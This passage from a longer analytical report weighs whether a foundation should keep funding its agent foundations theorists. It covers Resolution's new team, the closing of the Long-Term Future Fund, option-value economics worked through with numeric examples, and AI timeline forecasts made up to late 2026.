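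Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four others also published a paper on factored space models, a mathematical framework for describing cause and effect at different levels of detail. For example, a physicist can describe a gas by the motion of its molecules or by its temperature, and may want to know how causes at one level relate to causes at the other. Shallow Review, a directory of alignment research, lists this paper and Eisenstat's under *Natural abstractions*, a neighbouring field with an estimated one to ten full-time researchers. Neither Garrabrant nor Eisenstat is known to have published an account of his finances like Demski's, so it is hard to say how close either came to giving up.

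Some of MIRI's theorists left the subject. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years on alignment research there, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic technologies that could let parents have healthier or more intelligent children. This fits Soares and Yudkowsky's hope that enhanced humans will do alignment research. It also means he left because he preferred another approach, so more funding for theorists might not have kept him.

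### A new team at Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, started an organisation called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). They soon renamed it Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate between AI systems eight years earlier, leads it. Resolution combines theory with experiments and uses AI systems to speed up both. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

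Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, agreed in July to give Resolution $160 million. Coefficient's chief executive called this its biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Of the money, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The two organisations went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

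That summer, Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant joined Resolution with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni to form an agent foundations team. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they intend to continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". One of their first projects builds on Eisenstat's theory of concepts, another continues Demski's work on trust, and a third is a search for better foundations for game theory.

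The foundation had assumed restarting its programme would take three years. Resolution had an agent foundations team within about three months of its launch, because it could hire people who already knew the subject and one another. If those people had spent two years writing commercial software, they would have needed time to catch up, and some might have refused to come back.

Funding for theory returned even though Resolution's founders thought that superintelligence might arrive within a few years. They funded it because AI systems had become useful for mathematics and because they expected much more philanthropic money to become available. The foundation, by contrast, might expect to restart its programme if new forecasts made long timelines look more likely. Gillen isn't sure how much AI systems will help the team. He thinks its work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence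 comes soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. A theorist at Resolution can therefore share most of MIRI's pessimism about timing and still think the research is worth doing.

Resolution may do less for the next generation of theorists. It wants experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. Its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers, especially if Resolution recruits the people who would have taught them. Gillen's team does plan to take on interns and junior researchers later, which matters a lot if new ideas tend to come from people who learned the existing ideas when they were young.

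### Who else supports the subject

MIRI never employed everyone in the field, and other groups have emerged since 2024. Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair, researches agent foundations and trains newcomers. One of its contributors, Alfred Harwood, has a doctorate in physics and became interested in the subject through AI Safety Camp in January 2024, the same month MIRI announced its change of strategy. Iliad has given theorists a place to study and publish, and both of Demski's papers on trust came out through its conferences.

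PIBBSS, the fellowship for researchers from other sciences, is now called Principles of Intelligence. Kidd gave it $25,000 in 2024, partly as a hedge. He wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that some of the basic research it supported was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if advanced AI took longer than he expected. Kidd mostly worked on shorter-term research, but his reasoning is close to the foundation's reason for keeping two theorists.

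Governments have become possible funders too. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute that Irving came from, runs the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million from public and private partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and it chose 60. Grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The project covers subjects from cryptography to cognitive science, so agent foundations has to compete with many other fields for grants. Another British agency, ARIA, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Its aims overlap with those of agent foundations, but it focuses more on building tools for engineers.

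These grants may suit a mathematician with a university post, because the university can administer the money and will usually keep paying their salary when a grant ends. Demski had no such employer, and people in his position have depended more on funders that make small grants to individuals.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the best-known of these funders, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was a little over $40,000, which might support an independent researcher for a few months.

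In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead explained that the fund was closing because many other organisations now made similar grants and its managers had other work they thought more valuable. The closure wasn't due to the managers losing interest in AI safety. He also found grants to individuals legally complicated for the charity that housed the fund. Unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and over the years he had let this influence which ones he would consider.

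About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders choose whose judgement to rely on and share the cost of projects they all like. The platform accepts applications from individuals and expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. About $0.9 million more will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which launched on the same day, 11 August (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). It too will make small grants to individuals, typically under $150,000.

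An independent theorist can therefore still apply for money, and there may be more of it than before. The main risk is in the changeover. EA Funds has warned that its new team will answer applications more slowly at first, and Demski's experience suggests that a slow answer can matter almost as much as a refusal. The new fund also wants to help start organisations that can absorb large donations, which may suit a founder better than someone who needs five uninterrupted years to think. It has yet to earn donors' trust, too. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it won't rely on its earlier evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund when judging the successor. Another fund for individual donors, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, is also closing.

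### How reversible was the closure?

MIRI's decision proved largely reversible, at least for these three researchers. They lost some working time and spent two years without a common employer, but they kept publishing, and Demski taught several newcomers. If the foundation closed its programme in similar conditions, some of its theorists might well find other support and be available again in 2031.

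Three people are too few to estimate how likely a researcher was to stay in the subject. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of staying, all three would stay about half the time. If each had a 50 per cent chance, all three would still stay one time in eight. Their choices weren't independent, because they were friends and colleagues who gave one another reasons to continue. They are also the easiest to trace, since Gillen's announcement names them, while a theorist who took an ordinary job would leave little public record.

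They were also unusually well placed to continue their research. Garrabrant had led the work on logical induction, and Demski had been publishing for over a decade and had readers willing to pay him. A trainee with one unfinished paper would have had much less to show a donor, and in Tham and colleagues' study, trainees were the most likely to leave. MIRI closed the team while other funders were giving more to AI safety. If those funders had also cut back because they believed the same forecast, Demski might not have found a donor.

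Nobody knows what the team would have discovered between 2024 and 2026 if MIRI had kept it. It might have produced more by working together, or less because its leaders no longer believed in it and some of its work was secret. The new team is too young to judge whether it will do better. All three now work for an organisation whose only funder is Coefficient Giving, so they could all lose their jobs at once again if that funding ended.

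## Pricing the choice to keep a programme alive

Three of MIRI's theorists were working together again two years after losing their jobs, but the foundation must decide whether to keep its own five before it knows whether they would stay in the field if let go. Paying to keep them preserves the option of continuing the research if AI turns out to be far off. Economists began studying how to value such options in the 1970s, when they wanted to know whether to develop wild land. The foundation can use their methods to work out how likely long timelines would have to be to justify the cost of keeping the theorists, but not how likely long timelines are.

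### Why a funder might pay to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land whose future value as wilderness is uncertain. A government can preserve the land now and develop it later, but it can't get the wilderness back after developing it.

Imagine a valley where a dam would be worth $10 million if the government built it today and $9 million if it built it in five years. The wild valley is worth either $16 million or $1 million, with equal probability, and in five years the government will know which. The valley's average value is $8.5 million, so a government that compared averages would build the dam today. If it waits, it can keep the valley in the first case and build the dam in the second, for an average of $12.5 million. It should therefore wait, even if it is not averse to risk.

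Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Someone who treats an uncertain future as if the average outcome were certain will make irreversible choices too often.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. In the example, a government that would learn nothing in five years should build the dam now, because waiting would yield at most $9 million. A government that could cheaply restore the valley could also build now.

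Economists have used "option value" for two different amounts, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, works out how they are related. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to preserve the valley. Here it is $3.5 million, the difference between $12.5 million and $9 million. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's version, from their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, is the net gain from preserving the valley instead of building today. That is only $2.5 million, because waiting makes the dam less valuable. The foundation needs the net figure because keeping theorists while it waits for better forecasts isn't free.

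### When the same argument delays a new programme

Closing the foundation's programme is like building the dam, because the foundation may not get its theorists back. If it keeps them this year, it can still close the programme next year.

A funder with no theorists is in the opposite position. It can wait until next year to start a programme, but it can't recover salaries once it has paid them. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes most business investment the same way. Firms can't get the money back, but they can usually delay spending it, so waiting for news about prices or costs has value.

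In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) gives the example of a project that costs $3 today and will certainly pay $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now earns $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, earns an average of 0.5 × ($3.20 − $2) = $0.60, so the firm should wait even though the project is already profitable.

Uncertainty can therefore favour whatever a funder is already doing. Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck (2014), in *Investment Lags*, calculate the best plan for a firm that needs six years to build a plant, then produces at a cost of 1 per unit and sells at a price that fluctuates unpredictably. The firm should start building when the price reaches about 1.15 and stop producing only if it drops to about 0.79. At a price of 0.90, a firm without a plant should stay out of the market, while a firm with one should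 keep producing at a loss, because the price may recover and reopening would take another six years.

A funder can consistently refuse to start a programme that it would keep if it were already running. For example, two foundations with the same forecasts could both be right if one kept its theorists and the other declined to hire any. MIRI's critics sometimes treated support for an existing team and support for the subject in general as the same question.

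### How lead times weaken the case for waiting

The advice to delay a new programme assumes that a funder can wait for news and still act in time. In 1996 Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange added a long construction period to the standard model of investment and found that uncertainty then deters firms less and can even encourage them to start. If building takes six years, a firm that waits for high prices misses the first six years of them. A firm that starts early risks less than it seems to because it has time to respond if prices fall, as Al-Foraih and colleagues explain.

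In an invented example, a foundation with no theorists is thinking about hiring some. AI arrives in 2028 with probability 0.7 and in 2037 with probability 0.3, and the foundation will know which by 2028. The research costs 4 units of value, paid in equal yearly amounts, and a result ready before AI arrives is worth 20. For simplicity, the research always succeeds if it has enough time.

| Lead time | Average value of starting in 2026 | Average value of waiting until 2028 |
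|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 years | 4.2 | 0 |

If the research takes three years, the foundation should wait. It can start in 2028, finish in 2031 and avoid the 70 per cent risk of having spent two years on work that can't finish in time. If the research takes ten years, waiting means the result arrives in 2038, a year too late. Starting now costs 0.8 before the news arrives, and the foundation pays the other 3.2 only if it learns that it has time to finish:

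−0.8 + 0.3 × (20 − 3.2) = 4.24

More uncertainty can make an early start look even better. If the chance of the later date were 0.15 but the result were worth 40, the result's average value would stay the same. Starting the ten-year programme now would be worth 4.72 instead of 4.24, because the foundation would pay for the last eight years half as often.

Both results depend on the later date being 2037. If it were 2060, a ten-year programme could start in 2028 and finish in 2038, 22 years early, so waiting would be worth 4.8, more than starting now. A long lead time is a reason to hurry only if AI might arrive soon after the work could be finished.

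Economists disagree about how much a lag changes the effect of uncertainty on investment, partly because they make different assumptions. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that he could solve it with algebra. In his version, uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, moderate uncertainty encourages investment and high uncertainty discourages it again. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which uncertainty encourages investment.

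*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that if a firm values later income as much as earlier income and its lag exceeds a certain threshold, it should act exactly as it would if the future were certain. The long lag removes the firm's reason to wait, but doesn't give it a reason to hurry.

The right to abandon a project matters a great deal in these models. *Investment with an arithmetic process and lags* (Bar-Ilan, 2000) found that in one simple case, if the firm can never abandon the project, the length of the lag doesn't affect the best plan. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* calculates the value of the right to abandon a project before it is finished. The foundation's equivalent is a contract it can end in 2028 or 2031. If it promised five theorists ten years of salary, it would give up most of the advantage of starting early. But theorists on short contracts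 may take safer jobs, a drawback that the models leave out.

A lag can also make it harder to quit at the right time. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study races between researchers whose experiments take a long time to give results, and point out that such delays add to the risk of investing in research. A new drug, for example, typically takes 7.3 years from first human trial to approval, and some space missions take more than two decades to produce results. The foundation may know by 2028 whether AI is close, but it probably won't know by then whether a ten-year theoretical programme is going well.

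### What only the work can reveal

The foundation can learn when AI will arrive without employing theorists, because whether forecasts improve doesn't depend on what it does. But it can learn whether there is a usable theory of trust between an agent and its successor only if someone tries to find one.

Pindyck calls this second kind of uncertainty technical, and it has the opposite effect on the decision to wait. In his example, the first phase of a project costs $1. Half the time that is enough to finish it, and half the time a second phase costing $4 is necessary. The finished project is worth $2.80. The average cost of seeing it through is $3, so it looks like a bad investment. But the firm can pay for the first phase and give up if it turns out to need the second:

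−$1 + 0.5 × $2.80 = $0.40

The project is worth starting now, because the firm would learn nothing about the cost by waiting. The foundation could likewise pay for two years of work on the weakest assumption in a theorem about trust, and stop if nobody finds a way to replace it.

*A model of sequential investment*, a follow-up by Bar-Ilan and Strange, divides a project into two stages that each take time. If the lags are long enough, prices are uncertain enough and the project can be suspended, the firm should sometimes begin the first stage before conditions are good enough for the second. They call this exploratory investment. For the same reason, a small theoretical programme might be worth its cost even if a large one would not be.

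Pindyck's firm knows after the first phase whether it has finished, but a theorist who has failed to repair a proof after two years may be a month from success or working on something impossible, and other theorists may disagree about which. If no result would persuade the foundation to stop, the first phase hasn't given it much information. It would help to agree in advance on what would justify closing the programme, such as two years in which every new theorem still assumes what it was supposed to explain.

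The foundation also has less reason to pay for this information if someone else is already finding it out. Resolution's agent foundations team is now working on trust, among other subjects. A funder with no theorists of its own could watch that team for two years and learn something about how hard the problem is without spending anything. It would still have to hire people afterwards if it wanted to do more.

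### The break-even rule

The foundation can estimate how likely long timelines must be to justify keeping its existing programme. Let C be the value it gives up by keeping the theorists until 2031, when it expects the forecasts to be clearer. Let p be the probability that timelines are long.

If the foundation closes the programme and timelines prove long, it has to pay a restart cost, R. The restarted programme also has a lower chance of success, because it begins later and perhaps with less experienced people. Let Δq be the chance of success that it loses, and V the value of success. Closure then costs R + Δq·V on long timelines. If it costs nothing on short ones, its average cost is p × (R + Δq·V), and the foundation should keep the programme if this is more than C. In other words, it should keep the programme if

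p > C / (R + Δq·V)

All the amounts have to be in the same unit. Take one unit to be the good that the same money and people would do elsewhere, averaged over short and long timelines, so that C = 1. Restarting costs half a unit, success is worth 30, and closure lowers the chance of success from 30 per cent to 15 per cent. Then Δq·V = 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, and the threshold is

1 / (0.5 + 4.5) = 0.2

The foundation should keep the theorists if it thinks long timelines have more than a 20 per cent chance. If the only cost of closing the programme were the half unit needed to restart it, the threshold would be 1 / 0.5 = 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so in that case the foundation should close the programme even if it were certain that AI is decades away.

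The formula can overstate the loss, because a foundation that has closed its programme can always decide not to restart it. Say that restarting cost 6 units. The formula would put the loss at 6 + 4.5 = 10.5. But the restarted programme would be worth only 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, so the foundation wouldn't pay 6 for it. It would lose the value of the programme it had closed, which is 0.30 × 30 = 9. With q as the live programme's chance of success, the full version of the loss is

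loss = the smaller of R + Δq·V and q·V

The threshold in this example can't fall below 1/9, or about 0.11, however hard the programme is to rebuild. The example leaves out the salaries that a live programme would also have to pay after 2031. Counting them would reduce the foundation's maximum possible loss and so raise this minimum.

The rule also assumes that the theorists achieve nothing useful on short timelines. If their partial results were worth half a unit in that case, the main threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.11. But the forecasts may be no clearer in 2031, in which case the foundation would have to pay another unit to protect the same chance. If it knew this today, the threshold would double to 0.4. A funder that expects to be just as uncertain in ten years is paying for a permanent programme and should assess it on that basis.

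It may be better to keep some of the theorists than all or none. Suppose keeping two costs 0.4 units and reduces the loss on long timelines from 5 units to 2, because they preserve some of the group's knowledge and can train new people. Saving 3 units for 0.4 is worthwhile if p is above 0.13. Keeping the other three saves the remaining 2 units for 0.6, which is worthwhile only if p is above 0.3. Between those probabilities the foundation should keep two, which is roughly what people mean when they call a small programme insurance.

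### Should theorists wait until they know they have time?

Ryan Kidd and James Lucassen disagreed about this in the comments under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd's explanation of his grant to the fellowship for researchers from other sciences. Kidd thought agent foundations would be most useful if AI progress stalled for a long time, or if governments banned superintelligence while less capable AI systems worked on alignment.

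Lucassen replied that a ban would suddenly give everyone more time and make slower plans possible. He thought researchers should "hold off on working on the longer payback time plans" until they knew they had that time, because the decisive period still seemed likely to come soon.

The advice to hold off is sensible for someone who would otherwise start a new programme with a short lead time. But to follow it, a foundation that already employs theorists would have to close its programme or give them other work. Whether it should do that depends largely on how long the programme would take to restart.

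The break-even rule can show how much difference this makes. Assume that on long timelines AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2036 and 2060. If the theorists carry on, they have a 30 per cent chance of success and finish in 2036. If the foundation closes the programme and decides in 2031 to restart it, this delays the result by five years plus the time needed to rebuild. If rebuilding takes seven years, the result comes in 2048. AI arrives before then in half of the long-timeline cases, so the chance of success halves to 15 per cent.

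| Effect of closing until 2031 | Chance of success lost (Δq) | Probability of long timelines needed to justify keeping the programme |
|---|---|---|
| The delay does no harm | 0 | More than 1, so close it |
| Rebuilding is immediate | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Rebuilding takes 3 years | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Rebuilding takes 7 years | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Rebuilding takes 17 years | 0.275 | 0.11 |

In the earlier calculations, a field took roughly seven years to regrow if mathematicians joined from other fields and 17 years if they didn't. A foundation that thought long timelines had a 25 per cent chance should close its programme if rebuilding takes three years and keep it if rebuilding takes seven. The foundation doesn't know which figure is right, and two funders who agreed about everything else could reach opposite decisions because they estimated the rebuilding time differently.

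Closing the programme would lose the five years of work the theorists would have done in the meantime, even if it could be rebuilt immediately. Lucassen's advice applies to an existing programme most clearly if the delay does no harm. Delay would be harmless if the news of extra time came with a ban that lasted until the research was finished, however late it began, but not if the ban was short.

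Lucassen had another objection, which doesn't depend on restarting. He doubted that agent foundations research would pay off as an option if alignment proved unexpectedly hard, because he didn't think AI developers would use it. The most prominent approaches to alignment rely on AI improving gradually from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expected developers to keep using these easier methods even if good theoretical work existed. He thought people would probably be fine if progress was gradual, but would die if it was sudden.

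He could imagine two exceptions. Researchers might find evidence of a sudden jump that was convincing enough to make developers stop or change their plans, or theorists might find a method so good that it beat the existing ones even if progress was gradual. He thought both were unlikely, but added that this didn't make the work bad.

Keeping a programme alive is worth less if developers are unlikely to use its results. In the break-even example, a one in ten chance that developers would use a successful theory would reduce V from 30 to 3. The live programme would then be worth 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 units on long timelines, less than the 1 unit it costs to keep, so the foundation should close it at any value of p. If the chance of use were one in two, V would be 15 and the threshold would be 0.36.

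Lucassen's doubt carries less weight in the situations Kidd described. If governments had banned superintelligence because they thought existing methods were unsafe, they could keep the ban until developers had better methods. If AI stalled instead, developers would not face that pressure and might go back to the easiest method when progress resumed. The foundation should therefore ask why timelines might be long, as well as how likely long timelines are.

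### Why other funders may not keep the option open

Other organisations may not pay to keep a programme alive, even if doing so is worth more than it costs. Acemoglu (2010), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, explains why people may put too little effort into technologies that will become useful only after conditions change. His example is transport, where almost all research went into petrol vehicles until the early twenty-first century, even though many people expected alternatives to have a large market later.

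In his simplest model, a scientist divides her time between a technology that people already use and one that may replace it. If she improves the current technology, she can sell the improvement at once, and again in the next period if people still use that technology and nobody has improved on her work. If she improves the future technology, she earns money only if people switch to it and nobody has improved on her work by then. The patent system in the model lets later inventors build on her work without paying her.

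Suppose the chance of a switch and the chance that someone overtakes her are each one in two. Success with the current technology then brings her an average of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units of income, and success with the future one brings 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If her chance of success rises with the square root of the time she spends on each technology, she will spend about 4 per cent of her time on the future one.

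Society also benefits when others improve on her work. If each improvement makes the product 50 per cent better, a planner who wanted the most value for everyone would have her spend about 13 per cent of her time on the future technology. When the chance of being overtaken rises to nine in ten, her own choice falls to about 0.2 per cent, but the planner's figure rises to 15 per cent because more improvements will build on her work.

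A young alignment researcher has a similar problem. She can publish a paper this year on a fault she finds in a current model, and use it to get her next job. But if she proves a theorem that becomes useful in 2045, somebody may have published a better version by then and taken most of the credit. AI companies have even less reason to pay for the theorem, because their competitors could read it too.

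Acemoglu's model applies less to charities, which don't need to earn anything from what they fund. A charity that cared only about results could act like the planner. In the fuller version of the model, the market produces too little variety only when switches are likely enough, so a funder who thinks long timelines are very unlikely can't use the model to argue that theory needs more money.

Acemoglu's partial remedy is to have a varied group of researchers. Some may be better suited to the neglected technology, more optimistic about a switch, or more interested in it than in making money. Demski, for example, was willing to work for about half of what he thought he could earn elsewhere, so in effect he was paying for part of the option himself. But a field that relies on such people will lose those who can't afford to work for less, possibly including most of its trainees.

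Differences among donors can help in the same way. Kidd thought independent donors like him were well placed to support the speculative work that larger funders were leaving. But he also said he didn't really know how to evaluate it and would rather defer to experts. The experts on a neglected subject are often the people asking for the money, which makes it harder for a donor with unusual beliefs to find a programme worth funding.

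Charities may also rely on one another to pay for keeping a team. If Resolution keeps its team, the foundation can close its own programme with less risk, because experienced theorists will still be available in 2031. Suppose that on long timelines the foundation would lose 1 unit by closing if Resolution's team survives and 5 if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average loss is 3, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Coefficient Giving, which pays for Resolution's team, could make the same calculation about the foundation's theorists. If each closed its programme because it expected the other to continue, neither would have a team left to hire from.

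## How likely long timelines are and how much can be done in them

To use the break-even rule, the foundation must estimate the probability of long timelines. In the rule's main example, it should keep its theorists if that probability is above 20 per cent. Recent forecasts imply a probability of anywhere from about 10 per cent to more than 60 per cent that at least ten years remain. The foundation must also judge how much difference the theorists could make in that time.

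### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios of AI development, has some of the shortest timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. An AI company with such a system would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

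In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. They moved their dates mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI systems caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

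The group has often changed its forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65 per cent as fast as AI 2027, their scenario from the year before, had predicted. They later raised this to 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

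Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. He has said that AGI must at least be able to do the mental tasks people typically can. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but said that without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

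Other forecasters expect to wait longer. Metaculus users have been forecasting the answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), which covers a single system that could pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car and meet several other standards. In October 2025 the median forecast was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. By July 2026 the median was October 2032.

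In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether and when AI would outperform 90 per cent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, they gave a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on shorter-range questions, gave 2047.

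AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Company prefers AI researchers to the best human ones | Probably 2027, if nobody slows development | November 2026 |
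| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Shane Legg | AI can do people's typical mental tasks | 65% by 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | One system passes the conversation, model-car and other tests | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
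| Its superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | 2023 |

### Doubts about the evidence for 2027

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence in METR's report, because Anthropic redacted it to protect trade secrets. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) compares the report with one from OpenAI, which released richer data about its own research. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress.

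OpenAI's agents are improving quickly at short tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. But the rate varied a lot with the kind of work, and was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

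Original research seems harder for AI agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen the paper. Their best attempts achieved at most 15 per cent of the improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one innovation, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but inventing a technique is closer to what a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do than monitoring a training run is.

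The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), objects to forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks, because benchmark tasks tend to have clear right answers and real work is messier. He found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters share some of these doubts about method. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know what length of test task, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. In November they tried several methods, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or other data about Anthropic.

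These are good reasons to doubt that AI will arrive in 2027, but much weaker reasons to expect it to take until 2037. An agent that doubles its success rate in seven months could fall well behind the AI Futures Project's schedule and still arrive in 2030.

### Why the dates can't be averaged

The forecasts of 2027, 2032 and 2050 are for different kinds of AI, so all three could be right. The first is for AI that can take over AI research, the second for a system that can also build a model car, and the third for AI that beats most professionals in every office job. Their average is about 2036, when the theorists hope to finish, but it isn't a forecast for any of these kinds of AI.

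The forecasts also make different assumptions about policy. Lifland and colleagues' date for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for one. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for the possibility that governments will intervene. If p₀ is the chance of at least ten more years without a slowdown, and s is the chance of a slowdown long enough to provide ten years when they wouldn't otherwise have happened, the overall chance is

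p = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × s

If p₀ and s are both 10 per cent, p is 19 per cent. Someone can therefore agree with the AI Futures Project about the technology and still put the probability of long timelines at nearly one in five.

### The chance of at least ten more years

For the foundation, having ten more years means that AI able to do most intellectual work arrives after the end of 2036. None of the forecasters gave a probability for exactly this, but their answers allow rough estimates.

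- Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of the probability between June 2033 and June 2045. If they spread it evenly, about 43 per cent of the total falls after 2036. The median has since moved about eight months earlier, which lowers this to roughly 40 per cent.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent chance by 2050, so they must put at least 60 per cent after 2036. Multiplying two medians is only approximate, because different experts may have given them.
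- On a straight line between the two dates from AI Impacts, the chance of the milestone by the end of 2036 is about 30 per cent, which leaves 70 per cent for later.
- Lifland and colleagues leave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work won't arrive before 2028. If one in five of those cases lasted until the end of 2036, the chance of ten more years would be 7 to 13 per cent. The one in five is a guess, not their figure.

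A reasonable range for the foundation is 10 to 40 per cent. This range gives less weight to the two highest estimates because they concern every occupation or every task, and AI could do most intellectual work well before it met either standard. The AI Impacts survey is also three years old, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

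Both limits of the range are judgements. The upper limit depends on how far one discounts the high estimates, and the lower on the guess about one case in five and on some chance of a slowdown. A funder who trusted the institute's experts could defend 60 per cent, and one who found METR's report conclusive might go below 10 per cent. Because the range includes the 20 per cent threshold, a funder can't use the forecasts alone to decide whether to keep the theorists.

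### Probability and leverage

An unlikely scenario can still account for most of a programme's expected value, because each scenario contributes its probability multiplied by the difference the programme would make in it.

One reader of Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) guessed that short timelines make slow theoretical work about ten times less useful. If the theorists' work is worth 10 units on long timelines and 1 on short ones, and long timelines have a 20 per cent chance, the expected value is

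0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

Long timelines provide 2 of the 2.8 units, or about 71 per cent of the value. They would still provide slightly over half if their probability were only 10 per cent. The factor of ten is one person's guess, but the foundation shouldn't ignore long timelines just because they are less likely than short ones. It still has to compare the 2.8 units with the value of other ways to spend the money.

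Many people who work on AI risk think their efforts have more leverage if timelines are short, for two main reasons. Fewer people would have prepared for AI that arrives soon, so each of them would matter more. The risk that AI systems take control from people is also probably higher then, which leaves more risk to reduce.

### Forethought's estimates

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published in January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, questions this view. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

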